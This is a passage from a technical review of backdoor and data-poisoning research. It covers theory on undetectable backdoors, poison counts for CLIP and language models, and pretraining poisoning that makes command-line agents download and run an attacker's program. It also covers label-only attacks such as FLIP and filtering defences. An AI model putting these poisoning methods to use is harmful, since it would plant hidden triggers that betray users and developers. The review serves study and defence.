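The method comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 30 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 17, and uses P to compute 30 + 17 and 45 − 17. The user then uses P to add the two answers, 47 and 28, which gives 75. Each of the three calls fails at most 15% of the time, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which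 inputs P gets wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to models that predict a number. Suppose the true relationship between inputs and labels is close to linear, and the attacker may have corrupted the prediction at x*. The defender picks two random points on a line through x* and extrapolates linearly from the model's predictions there to estimate the label at x*. Each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input, and the model is accurate on most of those, so both predictions are probably good. The defender repeats this and takes the median estimate. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables.

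However, small errors grow when the defender extends the line. In the basic version, the error of a model with 1,000 input variables must be no more than 1/20,000 of the error the defender will accept. Versions for polynomials magnify errors much more. Another version produces a whole clean model instead of one prediction, for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. All these proofs assume that the true labels have a simple mathematical form and that the inputs follow a known distribution. Nobody has shown that recognising a face or a stop sign meets these conditions.

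The 2022 paper proposed the simpler defence of averaging the model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. This works only if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker can corrupt the predictions for every input near x*, so averaging them still gives the wrong answer.

### When a defender can recognise a trigger

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor might still recognise a trigger when it arrives, as STRIP tries to do. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

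1. The attacker chooses a function f and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance selects an input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that differs from f at x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with x*, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If attackers could choose x* themselves, they could make the two cases look identical.

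With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − VC · ε, up to a constant factor, and never below one half. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the given type of function is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions of that type can label in every possible way.

Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor changes the model's output on one input in a million. To check an input x*, the defender labels about 200,000 random inputs with the suspect model and trains a new model on them. The chance that this sample contains any changed input is at most one in five, so the new model's prediction at x* usually matches the output of the original model f. The defender repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect model, x* is probably a trigger. For a network with millions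 of weights, the VC dimension is so large that the defender would need an enormous sample.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, for defenders with realistic computing power, any class of functions that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend. Defence is sometimes easier than learning, as with decision trees that ask yes-or-no questions about uniformly random inputs. A leaf 20 questions deep in such a tree receives about one input in a million, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs involves a very deep leaf. The defender can flag any input that reaches one.

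If strong obfuscation exists, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a general program of moderate size so well that a defender who has both the full program and the trigger can do little better than guess. The proof uses a function whose outputs look random, so the defender doesn't know the right answer. In tasks such as recognising stop signs, people usually do know it. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether defence is possible for shallower circuits, which are too hard to learn under standard assumptions.

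### Networks trained in the ordinary way

The white-box proof for random features doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary network, because gradient descent changes all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting weights would survive training. It is also unclear what to compare the model with, since the distribution of honest weights is known exactly for a random layer but not for a trained ResNet18.

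The later white-box results each cover particular kinds of network, so they don't show that every ordinary model could contain an undetectable backdoor. No one has proved that inspecting an ordinary model's weights will always reveal a backdoor, either. But the signature construction applies to any model, so customers who use a model only through a remote service can't rule out a backdoor with any feasible number of queries.

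An attacker who can only poison data has a much harder task. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who use the labels of poisoned examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

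Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When learning the rule amounted to solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The defender in this theorem already has examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an earlier attack, and wants to work out the rule behind them. Kaneko doesn't prove that a defender without such examples could discover that a backdoor exists. The theorem also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, as many clean-label attackers do. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) describe provably undetectable triggers for data poisoning as an open problem.

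## How few poisoned examples an attack needs

An ordinary backdoor, with no proof of undetectability, can take very little poisoned data. Most papers measure the amount as a poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, but the number of examples matters more to an attacker who has to make them and get them into the training set. The two measures lead to different conclusions about large datasets. If an attack needs 0.1% of the data, a training set of ten billion examples needs ten million poisoned ones, which few attackers could supply. If 250 examples are enough for a dataset of any size, collecting more data gives no protection, and it may even help the attacker because a larger dataset has more sources that an outsider could tamper with.

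### Fifty-seven photographs

In 2017, face-recognition experiments by Chen and colleagues already suggested that an attack needs few poisoned examples. They used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people, and their attacker had seen neither these images nor the model. One trigger was a pair of purple sunglasses. The attacker pasted it onto photographs of various people and labelled them all as the target person. With 57 of these photographs, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 90%, even though they counted an answer only if the model was at least 85% confident. Accuracy on clean faces hardly changed.

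The number depended heavily on the trigger. The faint cartoon and noise patterns described earlier needed 115 images. Chen and colleagues also tried fading glasses to a fifth of their strength in the training images and showing them at full strength later. With 57 images, purple sunglasses had an ASR above 90%, but a large pair of black-framed reading glasses reached only 7.25%. The black frames needed about ten times as many images, possibly because they cover less of the face.

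Five poisoned images were enough for a narrower attack, in which the trigger was one photograph of one person. The ASR on slightly altered copies of that photograph was 100% in all ten repetitions. This is closer to targeted poisoning than to a BadNets-style backdoor, because an attacker cannot add the trigger to a picture of someone else.

Fifty-seven images in 600,000 is a poison rate of about 0.01%. But the average person in the dataset had only about 470 images, so the 57 would have made up roughly a tenth of the target's class. Pasted-on glasses are also an easy case, and experiments with everyday objects photographed in the scene have used poison rates of 15% to 25%.

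### Captioned images from the web

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions instead of class labels. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Training moves the representations of an image and its caption closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a new image, the user compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

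The attacker has no labels to change here, so they paste a small patch onto assorted images and pair each one with a caption about the target class, such as basketball. The captions have to vary because, if they were all the same, training could fit the pairs by moving that caption's representation without changing the image network. With many different captions, it is simpler for training to move the representation of every patched image towards basketball.

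Carlini and Terzis poisoned 300 of the 3 million captioned images in a public dataset, a rate of 0.01%. The trigger patch covered about half a percent of each image, and the attack succeeded 50% of the time. A targeted attack on a single image, with no trigger, succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned examples.

They then varied the size of the dataset. With 300 poisoned examples, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million, although the poison rate had fallen from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 examples, it held up until the dataset reached a million and weakened at two and three million. So there seemed to be a threshold above which adding clean data made no difference. (Carlini and Terzis measured strength here by how similar the model's representations of different patched images were, because an earlier measurement of the ASR itself had taken about 10,000 hours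 of GPU time.)

Larger models were easier to attack. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

Having few poisoned examples also limits how much the trigger's position can vary. With 75 examples, the model could learn a patch that was always in the same corner, but not one that moved around. With more than about 300, randomly placed patches worked much better, and the backdoor then responded to the patch anywhere in the image.

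### 250 documents

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had studied whether the effects of poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text survive post-training, but they trained models of every size on the same amount of text. Developers normally use more text for larger models, so poisoning 0.1% of it soon becomes unrealistic. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, an attacker would have to supply 260 million.

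In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoored model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

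Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant that the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, with three runs of each configuration. They gave some of the smaller models half or double the usual amount of text, so the result doesn't depend on training data increasing in proportion to model size.

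One likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the backdoor, as with BadNets. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any weakening that does occur.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. For the first, they took a 6.9-billion-parameter model halfway through its pretraining and trained it to switch from English to German after the trigger. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more of them when many fell into the same training batch, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates. For the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples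 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

However, gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach, and it appears straight after pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Searching the data for the attacker's chosen output may not reveal an attack. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz (2026) used optimised text, less than 0.005% of the training tokens, to teach models a secret that appeared nowhere in the training data.

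### A backdoor that runs a command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the harder problem of planting a backdoor that would survive clean post-training and make the model take a harmful action. The group, from Berkeley, the University of Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere, targeted command-line agents, which are language models whose output a computer runs as commands. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

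Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then gave each model three rounds of clean post-training: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

The experiments compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on a user's own machine. They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some were imitation chat transcripts in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary-looking texts, such as changelogs and forum answers, that state as fact that the command belongs with the trigger.

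The factual statements worked far better than the transcripts. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the main success rate was 92.7% with statements and 3.2% with transcripts. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way, but does not target false beliefs about how a system works. The model also generalised to file paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

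Hu and colleagues got the 92.7% by sampling 32 answers to each prompt and counting the prompt as a success if any of the 32 contained the command. They argue that an agent in use meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable, but the figure isn't comparable with the ASRs elsewhere in the literature. The share of single answers that contained the command, 50.9%, is closer to the usual measure. The table shows both figures for the factual statements, averaged over three training runs.

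| Model size | File path, any of 32 answers | File path, single answer | Rare string, any of 32 answers | Rare string, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Together, the two measures show that a few prompts with the rare string set off the command fairly often, while most almost never did. If every such prompt had had a 1.8% chance of success per answer, about 44% would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries (1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44), but only 10.5% did.

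Clean models never issued the attacker's command, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. But the two triggers appeared in different kinds of prompts. The rare string came with routine tasks such as listing files, and Hu and colleagues had removed any that involved downloading or installing something. The file paths came in requests to set up a machine, and the published example is a request to use a remote set-up script. Downloading and running a script is a natural response to that request, which may account for part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The controls did not include the same set-up requests without the path, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the path rather than the type of request.

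Attack success rose with model size in every comparison, and Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. They are extrapolating from three small models, all trained on the same amount of text.

### A percentage and a fixed count

The two results don't conflict, although one is a percentage and the other a number of documents. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents constant. Hu and colleagues' main experiments used one dataset size and one poison rate (0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents), so they can't show whether the percentage or the number made the attack work.

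Hu and colleagues tried smaller numbers of poisoned examples in single runs, mostly with less text for the smaller models. The next table shows the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 answers after all post-training.

| Trigger and number of poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
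|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| Rare string, 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| Rare string, 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| File path, 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| File path, 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |

In this experiment, 250 documents had no effect, although that number reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' work. The behaviour is more demanding here, because the model has to give an exact command instead of random text, and it was measured after post-training. The documents were also much shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680, so 2,500 of them contain only slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250.

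The claim of a near-constant count is only that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given behaviour doesn't grow with the dataset. That number isn't 250 for every behaviour, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

Nobody knows yet whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for agents. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate went from 0.6% to 20.8% and back to 0.8% as the models and datasets grew, which fits neither a constant number nor a constant percentage. This variation is probably mostly chance, since the success rate for the rare string ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% when Hu and colleagues repeated the largest model's training at a 0.1% poison rate. For the file-path trigger on that model, they tested nothing between 250 documents, which failed, and about 500,000, so the number an attacker would need could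 lie anywhere in that range.

### Fewer examples, stronger trigger

An attacker with few examples can compensate by making the trigger stronger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out the exchange rate for a model simple enough to solve exactly:

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier with weights w. The second depends on the square of the input's value along one direction, u, and β sets the strength of this dependence. The constant c shifts the result. The points in each of the two classes are normally distributed. The attacker takes a share q of one class, moves those points a distance α in the trigger direction, and gives them the other label.

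First suppose that the model can't learn new features, so β is zero and only the linear part trains. The poisoned points shift the weights along the trigger direction by an amount proportional to qα. A triggered test input also lies a distance α in that direction, so its score changes in proportion to qα × α, or qα².

If the model can learn features, training can align u with the trigger and turn the squared term into a trigger detector. The detector's strength β grows in proportion to qα². A triggered input has a squared value of about α² along u, so its score changes in proportion to qα² × α², or qα⁴.

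To keep the ASR the same with fewer poisoned examples, the attacker has to keep qα² or qα⁴ constant. The required trigger strength, which Seddik and Seddik call the budget curve, is therefore

- without feature learning: α proportional to q^(−1/2)
- with feature learning: α proportional to q^(−1/4)

Suppose the poison rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, so the attacker has 100 times fewer poisoned examples. The trigger then has to be √100 = 10 times stronger if the network doesn't learn features, but only 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times stronger if it does. A pattern that changed pixels by 4 levels would need to change them by 40 in the first case and by about 13 in the second. Modern networks do learn features, so a defender who assumes they don't will expect a much more visible trigger than the attacker needs.

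Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism behind the near-constant count for language models, but it explains only part of that finding. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows a hundredfold, the poison rate falls a hundredfold, and under their formula the trigger must still be 3.2 times stronger. Souly and colleagues left the trigger unchanged and found the attack no less effective. It is also unclear what "strength" would mean when the trigger is a phrase.

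The theory also assumes that u points in the best direction for the attacker. When the direction was set by training in Seddik and Seddik's experiments, the overlap with the trigger was 60% to 95% of the maximum. Their experiments, on pairs of image classes such as ships and birds, matched the predicted slopes, but only at poison rates between 1% and 36% of the source class, which are thousands of times higher than the rates language-model attackers work with.

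### When a stronger trigger backfires

The budget curves assume that the trigger has the same strength in training and in use. An attacker often can't arrange that, since a sticker on a sign, for example, can only be so large. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, kept the test-time trigger fixed and asked how strong the one in the training data should be. For a linear model trained with squared error, the weight that the model gives to the trigger direction is approximately

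weight(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the data and the poison rate. The weight peaks at α = √(B/C) and then falls. With all three constants equal to 1, it is 0.5 at a strength of 1 but only 0.24 at a strength of 4.

This happens because a very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to fit. Even a small weight, multiplied by a large α, produces the label the attacker chose, so training leaves the weight small. That weight is then too small for a weaker trigger to work at test time. The model also uses less of its capacity to fit the poisoned examples, so its accuracy on clean data rises. Flynn and colleagues proved similar results for other common loss functions.

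They saw both effects in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 5% poison rate and a 2 × 2 pixel trigger. Chen and colleagues had also seen the drop in ASR with blended noise. Doubling the strength of the training trigger to make up for having few poisoned examples can therefore be a mistake unless the attacker can also strengthen the test trigger.

The trigger's direction also matters. Flynn and colleagues found that a trigger works best along the direction in which clean data vary least, because the clean examples then do little to counteract the effect of the poisoned ones. This fits the checkerboard attack, whose pattern rarely appears in natural photographs.

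### A single poisoned example

In some models one example is enough. Peinemann and colleagues proved this for an attacker who has never seen the training data, and the argument for linear classifiers is short. The victim chooses weights f that minimise

½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f · x)

where each label y is 1 or −1 and C is a constant. The sum penalises every example that the classifier gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. At the minimum, f equals C times the sum of y · x over the penalised examples.

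The attacker adds one example of length r in a random direction, with the label 1. In data with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to every clean example, so the cosine of the angle is at most some small number τ. If none of the n clean examples is longer than R, each can lower the poisoned example's score by at most CτRr. The poisoned example raises its own score by Cr². As long as it is penalised,

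score ≥ C(r² − nτRr)

If r is large enough for the right-hand side to reach 1, the classifier is guaranteed to give the poisoned example a score of at least 1. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds B times the poisoned example to an input, where B is the largest absolute score the classifier gives to clean data. The input's own score is at least −B and the trigger adds at least B, so the total can't be negative and the classifier picks the target class.

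The attacker must know the training algorithm, the type of model and the values of n, C, R and B, but doesn't need to know any individual training example. For multilayer networks with ReLU activations, Peinemann and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows how quickly the model's output can change near the poisoned example.

The difficulty is that r must be very large. With 10,000 clean examples, R and C equal to 1 and τ equal to 0.1, the poisoned example has to be about 1,000 times as long as the longest clean one. No ordinary image file could hold such values, and a simple range check would reject them. For a fixed τ, the required length also grows in proportion to the dataset, so the attacker in effect replaces many poisoned examples with one enormous one. Flynn and colleagues' warning about strong triggers doesn't apply, because the test-time trigger grows with the poisoned example.

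In experiments on images, spam and other data, Peinemann and colleagues reached a 100% attack success rate with much smaller examples than the proof requires. They did not study whether a defender would notice the examples, so the theorem shows that one example can be enough under these assumptions, but not that the attack is practical.

### Choosing which examples to poison

An attacker with room for only 20 images can also gain by choosing them well. Some earlier methods train a surrogate model and score each image separately, for instance by how often the model forgets its label during training, how uncertain its prediction is, or how much the image would influence the backdoor. A simpler method looks for images with a lot of fine detail. Because each image is scored separately, the top 20 may all be alike, and 20 similar pictures of frogs would teach the model little about how to classify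 a ship with the trigger.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Matters*, choose the images as a set instead:

1. Run every image outside the target class through a publicly available network and record its latent representation.
2. Divide the representations into as many clusters as there are images to poison.
3. Take the real image nearest the centre of each cluster, add the trigger and change its label to the target class.

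The attacker tries to minimize the average squared distance from each candidate image to the nearest chosen one, so that every kind of image has a representative nearby. The selection doesn't use the trigger, so the attacker can reuse the same images with a different trigger. It also doesn't require training a surrogate model or knowing anything about the victim's model.

Yang and colleagues tested patch and blended triggers on three datasets, poisoning from 20 images on CIFAR-10 (a poison rate of 0.04%) to 150 on Tiny-ImageNet. Of the seven methods they compared, theirs had the highest average attack success rate for every combination of trigger and dataset. Across all six combinations it averaged 96.3%, an average of 4.6 percentage points above the best alternative in each.

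The gain over other careful methods is therefore modest, and the choice of trigger can matter much more, as it did with the two pairs of glasses. Yang and colleagues' attacker can also choose from the whole clean training set and change its labels. But someone who only uploads new images would have to guess what the rest of the dataset contains.

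## Attacks with little knowledge of the data, labels or model

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture but can see the whole clean training set. In many attacks that researchers call "black-box", the attacker likewise lacks only one kind of information. Someone who uploads pictures to a website, or labels them for a small fee, knows much less. Such an attacker may have only part of the data and usually has to guess the architecture. They may also be unable to change the images.

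### Holding only part of the data

*Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) considers a victim who combines a private collection with data from several public sources. The attacker can change the images and labels in one of these sources but otherwise knows only the names of the classes. The attacker's data may be a small random sample of the training set, cover only some of the classes, or come from a different kind of source, such as web photographs when the victim's model classifies the tiny CIFAR-10 images.

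Having only a small random sample of the data hardly restricts a simple attack, because an attacker can paste a patch on some images without seeing the rest. The other two cases are harder. Suppose the target class is "fish" and the attacker has only pictures of cars. Every poisoned image then shows a car with the trigger, and the model learns to use both as evidence for "fish". When the attacker later puts the trigger on a ship, the evidence from the car is missing. Li and colleagues call this entanglement. They found that it weakened blended triggers more than patches, and they attribute this to the features of a blended photograph being more like those of ordinary images.

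Their remedy uses CLIP, the public model that matches images with captions, instead of a surrogate trained on the victim's data. For each image x, the attacker looks for faint noise δ that solves

minimise ‖c(x + δ) − (1/C, …, 1/C)‖², with no pixel value changed by more than 8 levels

Here C is the number of classes, and c(x) lists CLIP's scores for how well the image matches each class name, scaled to add up to 1. With ten classes, the noise pushes all ten scores towards 0.1. The image then contains little evidence of its class, so the model has to rely on the trigger.

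The attacker also uses CLIP to design the trigger. One version is a pattern that moves every image towards the target class, much as in Narcissus. Another version works for any target class. It is a pattern p that maximises

cos(v(x + p), v(x₁ + p)) / cos(v(x + p), v(x))

where v is CLIP's latent representation, x and x₁ are two different images, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two representations. The ratio is high when triggered images resemble one another but not their clean originals. Preparing 500 images with both the noise and this trigger took about two minutes on one GPU.

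On CIFAR-100, with a random sample and a poison rate of 1.5%, this trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.8%, compared with 87.8% for a patch and 82.5% for blending. The advantage was much smaller on satellite photographs, which differ from the web pictures CLIP learned from. When the attacker had images from only one class, a plain patch had an ASR of 69.2% and the best CLIP-based attack 72.2%. Replacing CLIP with a version fine-tuned on satellite images raised the CLIP-based attack's ASR to 86.5%. In these tests, the attacker poisoned 5% of only 1,050 images, or about 52, which is slightly more than an average class contained.

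The method is weakest when the attacker has only target-class images and must leave their labels correct. Li and colleagues report that the noise improved the ASR by 110% to 229% in this case, but these gains are relative, so an increase from 5% to 15% would count as 200%. They acknowledge that the ASR remained poor until they doubled the limit on the noise, which made the noise easier to see.

On CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 2%, attackers who had none of the victim's data and put triggers on assorted photographs from another source did better than attackers who had only one class of CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the photographs. Yang and colleagues also found that variety matters when choosing images to poison.

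### Changing only the labels

Developers often pay crowds of anonymous workers to label images, and these workers can't alter the images. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces attacks by false labelling to at least 2011, but the early ones made a classifier worse overall and used no trigger. It seems impossible for someone who controls only the labels to plant a backdoor, because none of the training images contains the trigger.

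Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that it is possible. The effect of an example on a model's weights depends on its label as well as its pixels, so a well-chosen set of clean images with false labels can push the weights in nearly the same direction as triggered images would. Their attack, FLIP, finds such a set in three steps:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate model with an ordinary dirty-label backdoor and saves its weights at many points during training.
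2. From a saved point θₖ, the attacker compares two training steps. One uses a batch that includes triggered images and leads to weights θₖ₊₁. The other uses clean versions of the same images, with adjustable labels, and leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker adjusts the labels to minimise ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖², and repeats this from other saved points.
3. The adjusted labels are mixtures, such as 30% truck and 70% deer. The attacker picks the images where a wrong class leads the correct one by the most, gives them the wrong label outright, and leaves all other labels alone.

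If the ratio in the second step were always zero, the false labels would train exactly the same model as the triggered images. In practice the match is imperfect. Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs just under an hour of GPU time.

The table shows their main results for attacks that make a model classify trucks as deer on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a fainter version of SIG's stripes that changed each pixel by at most 6 levels.

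| Labels changed | Poison rate | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 92.4% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 92.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 89.9% |

The attack's success depends heavily on which images are relabelled. Relabelling 1,000 randomly chosen images from the source class gave an ASR of only 16%. Relabelling all 5,000 images in the class raised the ASR to 95%, but it left the model with no correctly labelled examples of that class and reduced clean accuracy to 83%.

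The attack's success also depends on the trigger. A patch in all four corners gave an ASR of 95% with 300 false labels, while three altered pixels gave only 30% with 1,500. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) closely reproduced the result for the stripes, but reported an ASR of 32% for a patch in a single corner.

FLIP does not alter any images, but it leaves obvious labelling mistakes. Dey and Islam counted 1,209 images falsely labelled "deer" among the 1,500 changes, so about one in five images in the deer class showed something else, usually a truck.

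A group of dishonest workers would probably label only part of a dataset. Jha and colleagues simulated this by showing the attacker a random share of the images. With 1,500 false labels, the attack success rate was 98.5% when the attacker saw 80% of the data, 74.1% at 40% and 21.8% at 20%. At 20%, the attacker had to mislabel 15% of the images they saw, an error rate that a simple quality check might catch.

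Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" on clean images. This was supposed to remove backdoors, and an ordinary backdoor in the teacher had an ASR of only 0.2% in the student. But a teacher can return mixtures of classes instead of single labels, which gives an attacker who controls it more freedom. When each label combined 80% of the correct label with 20% of FLIP's mixture, the student's ASR was 86% and its clean accuracy was 93.7%.

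### Guessing the architecture

FLIP needs a surrogate, and the attacker may choose the wrong kind. Jha and colleagues tested several combinations, again with 1,500 false labels and the striped trigger.

| Victim | ASR with a matching surrogate | ASR with a different surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 99.8% | 95.2% (ResNet-18) |
| ResNet-18 | 82.4% | 98.0% (ResNet-32) |
| VGG-19 | 69.5% | 63.0% (ResNet-32) |
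| Pretrained vision transformer, last layer only | not tested | 40.2% (ResNet-32) |

Among the networks trained from scratch, using the wrong surrogate did little to weaken the attack, and for ResNet-18 it made the attack stronger. Changing the training algorithm also made little difference. A ResNet-32 trained with another optimiser still had an ASR of 99.0%. The attacker's knowledge of the images mattered far more. Jha and colleagues conclude that the choice of labels depends mainly on the data and the trigger, and only weakly on the model.

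The transformer was harder to attack, probably because the victim trained only its last layer. The earlier layers kept the features they had learned from other data, so the false labels could not make them respond to the trigger.

Sleeper Agent lost much of its effect on other architectures. Narcissus kept most of its effect, probably because it looks for features typical of the target class, which different networks are likely to share. Sleeper Agent depends more on the details of one network's weights.

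Feng and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for successful transfer. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average latent representations of two classes. The boundary between the classes runs through a band of representations z for which

|(z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)| ≤ ε

where ε sets the width of the band. Few training images fall inside it, so little clean data resists an attacker who wants to move the boundary. In their experiments, five to ten relabelled images in the band were enough to give nearly all of it to the target class. Feng and colleagues argue that such bands exist whatever the architecture. But an attacker who finds one with a surrogate also needs the victim to place roughly the same images near its boundary. That is plausible for two networks trained on similar photographs, but less so when the victim's data or pretraining is very different.

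### Filtering out false labels

Jha and colleagues found that clustering and a method based on Spectral Signatures mostly failed against FLIP with the striped trigger, while SPECTRE, the most sophisticated of the latent detectors described earlier, reduced the ASR to 1.7%. Dey and Islam repeated the test in October 2026 and found that SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, 10,000 images in all, to remove 1,500 false labels.

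They suspected that the detectors were looking in the wrong place. These detectors examine the latent representations of a model trained on the suspect labels, and such a model has already learned to treat the mislabelled trucks as deer. Dey and Islam instead used DINOv2, a public image network that has never seen the dataset's labels. They averaged its representations for each class and scored each image by

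score = (similarity to the closest class average) − (similarity to the average of its labelled class)

A truck labelled "deer" gets a high score because it is much more similar to the average truck than to the average deer. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and trains a new model.

| Defence | Images deleted (truck / dog) | ASR, truck to deer | ASR, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 99.7% | 94.7% |
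| SPECTRE | 10,000 / 10,000 | 1.0% | 51.3% |
| Class averages from DINOv2 | 2,981 / 2,728 | 0.2% | 24.3% |
| Model trained on correct labels | none needed | 0.1% | 6.1% |

A separate check, which compares an image's label with those of its nearest neighbours, confirmed the diagnosis. On the dog-to-cat attack, it ranked a false label as more suspicious than a correct one 55% of the time with the poisoned model's representations, barely better than chance. The figure was 97% with DINOv2's representations and 99.5% with those of a model that had the same architecture as the poisoned one but was trained on correct labels.

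The defence works less well on similar classes, such as dogs and cats, because some images of one look like the other. Dey and Islam counted the images an attacker could relabel without the new label differing from those of most neighbouring images. They found 265 for relabelling dogs as cats and none for relabelling trucks as deer. About a quarter of the attack also survived for two other pairs, which had 72 and 82 such images.

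A defender who uses the ranking figure to choose a defence can also end up with the worse one. On dog to cat, Confident Learning, an established method, ranked false labels slightly better overall than the class averages did (95.9% against 95.1%). But when both methods deleted the same number of images, the attack success rate was 67% with Confident Learning and 26% with the class averages. The overall figure includes ranking quality further down the list, which doesn't affect the result because the defender deletes only the images at the top.

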